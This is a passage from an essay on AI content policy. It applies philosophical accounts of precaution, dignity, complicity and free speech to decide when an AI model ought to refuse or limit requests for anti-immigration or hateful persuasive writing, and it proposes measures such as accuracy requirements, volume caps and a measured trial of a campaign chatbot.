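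Defenders reply that Sunstein describes an unusually crude version of the principle. The economist Alan Randall notes that the objection works only if any risk triggers precaution and the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. Most versions require a grave danger. The philosopher Daniel Steel adds two tests. The first is consistency, which means that the standard of evidence and harm used to justify a precaution must not also forbid it. The second is that, among the precautions that pass the first test, one should choose the precaution with the smallest overall drawbacks.

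A ban on all arguments for lower immigration fails the consistency test. If a speculative risk that a debate brief will lead to violence justifies refusing to write it, then an equally speculative risk that censorship will provoke a violent backlash rules out refusing. A ban on the pamphlet passes the test because it is hard to think of a comparably grave and realistic danger in refusing to write it.

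Sunstein's own position is closer to this than it sounds. In *Paralyzing Principle*, he accepts that it makes sense to spend money to prevent a small chance of complete disaster. But agreeing on the outline doesn't give a company a threshold. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues against Gardiner that precaution is a collection of different practices with no common scale of strength. The four conditions do leave whoever applies them to decide what counts as "unacceptable" and "realistic".

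Precaution also has a worse record with speech than with chemicals. Steel examined supposed cases of excessive precaution and found that the measures were mostly mild and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* points to many cases in which governments used bans on dangerous sedition to suppress legitimate protest against wars.

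In *Hate Speech Laws, Legitimacy, and Precaution*, the philosopher Alexander Brown applies the precautionary principle to hate speech laws. He argues that where there is at least minimally adequate evidence that hate speech frightens its targets out of public debate, those who want to permit it should have to show that it doesn't. The legal scholar James Weinstein calls this indefensible because such a law certainly silences bigots to prevent a merely possible silencing of others. Brown answers that a narrow law leaves speakers other ways to make their point, whereas a frightened target may stop speaking altogether.

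Weinstein's objection is much weaker against an AI's refusal than against a law, because after a refusal the pamphleteer may still write, print and distribute the pamphlet, and nobody will be fined for it.

### Dignity and complicity

Some reasons for refusing don't depend on whether any reader changes their mind. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that everyone in a decent society is entitled to an assurance that they can live, work and go out as an equal, without expecting abuse or exclusion, and that this assurance is a public good, like clean air. A University of Oxford summary of his argument lists anti-gay leaflets among the things that damage this assurance.

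Waldron distinguishes this harm from offence. A newspaper cartoon that shows a religious leader as a terrorist may offend believers deeply, but it doesn't deny their standing as members of society. The pamphlet does deny its targets that standing, and the op-ed against refugees would too if it called them a lower kind of person, but not if it argued about housing and public money. The dignity argument separates the four requests by content, in much the same place as OpenAI's rules do.

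The dignity approach still needs evidence, though of a different kind. Bousquet (2022), in *Words That Harm*, defends the approach but acknowledges that its supporters must show both that hate speech can erode its targets' dignity and that regulation can protect it. The second is especially hard for an AI company to show, because if the pamphleteer copies an old leaflet from a website, the family's assurance suffers just as much as if the AI had written a new one. Simpson (2013), in *Dignity, Harm, and Hate Speech*, examines the idea that hate speech helps sustain whole social structures that lower a group's status. If the harm works this way, one pamphlet adds very little to it, and the case for refusing again depends on the total effect of many pamphlets.

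The argument from complicity does not depend on whether users could get the same text elsewhere. A getaway driver is still complicit even if the robbers could have used another driver. Howard (2024), in *The Ethics of Social Media*, argues that a platform can be complicit in wrongs when it supplies a space in which people will foreseeably commit them. A company whose model writes an insult is more closely involved than one that hosts it, and more than the maker of a word processor, which contributes nothing to the choice of words.

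Complicity is the best argument for a single company to refuse the pamphlet when every rival would write it, because the reason for refusing doesn't shrink as the added share approaches zero. But complicity requires a wrong, so the argument gives no reason to refuse a moderator who needs insults to test a filter, or a student who needs a brief. A company is also responsible only for what it could foresee, and requests rarely come with a reliable statement of purpose. On its own, complicity gives a company a reason to avoid taking part in a wrong, but it doesn't show that refusing makes the family any safer.

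The same reasoning makes OpenAI's exception for editing harder to defend. A model that polishes a hateful draft has helped produce it, even if the user could have corrected the grammar with another tool.

### The reader's own judgment

John Stuart Mill accepted that speech can do harm but still thought most harmful speech should be free. In *On Liberty* (1859), he wrote that people may print the claim that corn dealers starve the poor, but may be punished for shouting it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. The difference is whether someone has time to answer the claim before the harm occurs.

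On that test, the same pamphlet could be permissible in a quiet town and punishable in one where a gang is already attacking the minority. An AI seldom has enough information to tell which situation applies. Mill's test also separates the op-ed from the campaign group's chatbot, even if their content is the same. Other writers can answer an op-ed in the next day's paper, but a chatbot's conversations are private, so critics aren't present to object and may never learn what it claimed.

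The philosopher Thomas Scanlon went further in 1972. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression"* sets out his "Millian Principle", under which two kinds of harm can never help justify legally restricting expression. One is the harm people suffer by coming to hold false beliefs, and the other is the harm from acts that people commit only because the expression convinced them the acts were worth committing. Scanlon's reason is that people who think for themselves could not accept a government with the authority to decide which arguments they may hear.

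Scanlon's principle does not protect threats or expression that gives people the means to cause harm, such as instructions for making nerve gas. A letter that names a family's children and their school could count as a threat. But almost all the conversions in the estimate of lasting converts happen through the reader's own judgment. If an AI company had to follow the principle, it would have to leave those conversions out of its calculation, however accurate the numbers were.

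It doesn't have to, for two reasons. First, Scanlon's argument limits what states may do because they command obedience, which a newspaper doesn't do when it declines an op-ed. Second, Scanlon complicated the theory in 1978, partly because listeners have an interest in accurate information, which a restriction on false claims can serve. Deception is also hard to defend on other accounts of free speech. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin values speech as the sincere sharing of what people think. That excludes lies, including invented testimony from a hundred neighbours who all agree about a minority, because it doesn't express anyone's thoughts.

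The comparison with a newspaper weakens as AI companies grow. A writer whom one newspaper turns away can try hundreds of others, but a few companies supply most of the leading AI models. If people come to do most of their writing with AI, a rule that those companies share could affect public debate as much as a law, without a vote, a court or a right of appeal. Philosophers already disagree about social media. Some see platforms as publishers, free to host what they like, while Matthew Kramer sees the largest as public forums, bound by the same principle of free expression as a government. An AI company can hold power like a government's even though its model is not a forum and people remain free to post what it refuses to write.

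Whichever view is right, the rules should be public. *The Democratic Perils of Hidden Moderation* (Blog of the APA, 2025) argues that users can't identify or contest unfair treatment if nobody tells them about it. Legal scholars would add that rules on speech should ban somewhat less than is actually harmful, so that people whose speech comes close to being harmful don't have to fear a mistake. Given how a 0.27% error rate affected the calculation above, this is also good advice for a company that cares only about consequences.

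How much a refusal censors and how much harm it prevents both depend on how easily the requester can get the text elsewhere. A refusal does very little of either if the text is easy to get, but otherwise it may prevent a great deal of harm and also suppress an argument that nobody else will write. A company therefore can't consistently claim both that its refusals protect the public and that they restrict nobody.

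### What each approach recommends

The table applies the approaches to five kinds of request. The last column covers what a company should do if it accepts free-speech limits on itself.

| Kind of request | Evidence-based rule | Precaution | Dignity and complicity | Free speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy advocacy | Write it | Write it | Write it if it doesn't demean anyone | Write it |
| False factual claims about a group | Use only accurate claims | Use only accurate claims | Don't present falsehoods as fact | Divided between rebutting and restricting |
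| Dehumanising text to distribute | Refuse if enough people then give up | Refuse | Refuse | Write it unless it threatens or incites imminent harm |
| Bulk or deceptive use | Limit volume, refuse deception | Set stricter limits | Refuse deception | Accept limits that ignore viewpoint |
| Live persuasion of a third party | Depends on measured effects | Start small | Depends on the content | Allow it if the chatbot is open about what it is |

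All four approaches favour writing ordinary policy advocacy, and none requires a company to help with deception. They also favour helping a teacher or moderator with hateful material if the purpose is plausible, although a company following the evidence-based rule would want to know how many pamphleteers falsely claim such a purpose.

When a request involves false claims about a group, requiring the model to use only true claims works better than refusing. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, this requirement cut the effect of GPT-4o's arguments for conspiracy theories by more than half. Unlike a refusal, it also gives an unsure requester accurate information. Free-speech advocates would get most of what they want, since the requester may still argue for the same conclusion. Because selective truths can still mislead, the company would also need to require context, such as how rare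 the crimes in a pamphlet are, which takes more judgment from the model.

Limits on scale suit bulk requests for a similar reason. Suppose 990 people want one text each and ten people want 500 each. A cap of 20 per person would cut the total from 5,990 texts to 1,190, or by 80%, without refusing anyone's first request. The student and the columnist would never notice the cap. It also doesn't require the model to classify opinions as dangerous, because it applies equally to arguments for and against immigration. A determined operator can open more accounts or use an open-weight model, so the cap mostly makes bulk production harder, and companies would still need to look for groups of accounts that behave alike.

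Compromise is hardest over dehumanising text. Removing the false claims from a pamphlet that calls people inferior doesn't help much, because its main claim is an insult and a single copy can frighten a family. The remaining objection is that an AI company should be as neutral as a state, and people who hold this view can reasonably fear what companies might refuse next. But refusal doesn't take away the pamphleteer's right to speak, and the company has a strong reason not to write the pamphlet, so refusal seems justified even if the company expects it to prevent very little.

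The campaign group's chatbot is the most difficult case. Its position is lawful, which counts in favour of allowing it. Yet it persuades people in private, and nobody has measured how a current model affects strangers who didn't sign up for a study. Randall's account of precaution favours remedies that both protect people and produce evidence. A company could allow the group 1,000 conversations and require the chatbot to make only accurate claims and to disclose that it is an AI and who is paying for it. The company could then survey a random sample of the strangers and a control group that it had randomly assigned to a chatbot on an unrelated subject, and survey both groups again after a month.

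If the lasting effect were near zero, the company could raise the limit. If it were large, the company would have to decide how much power to change minds any one campaign should be able to buy, which can't be settled by measurement. It would also have to apply the same limit to a group arguing for more immigration, whose chatbot might well be more persuasive, judging by the tuition experiment.
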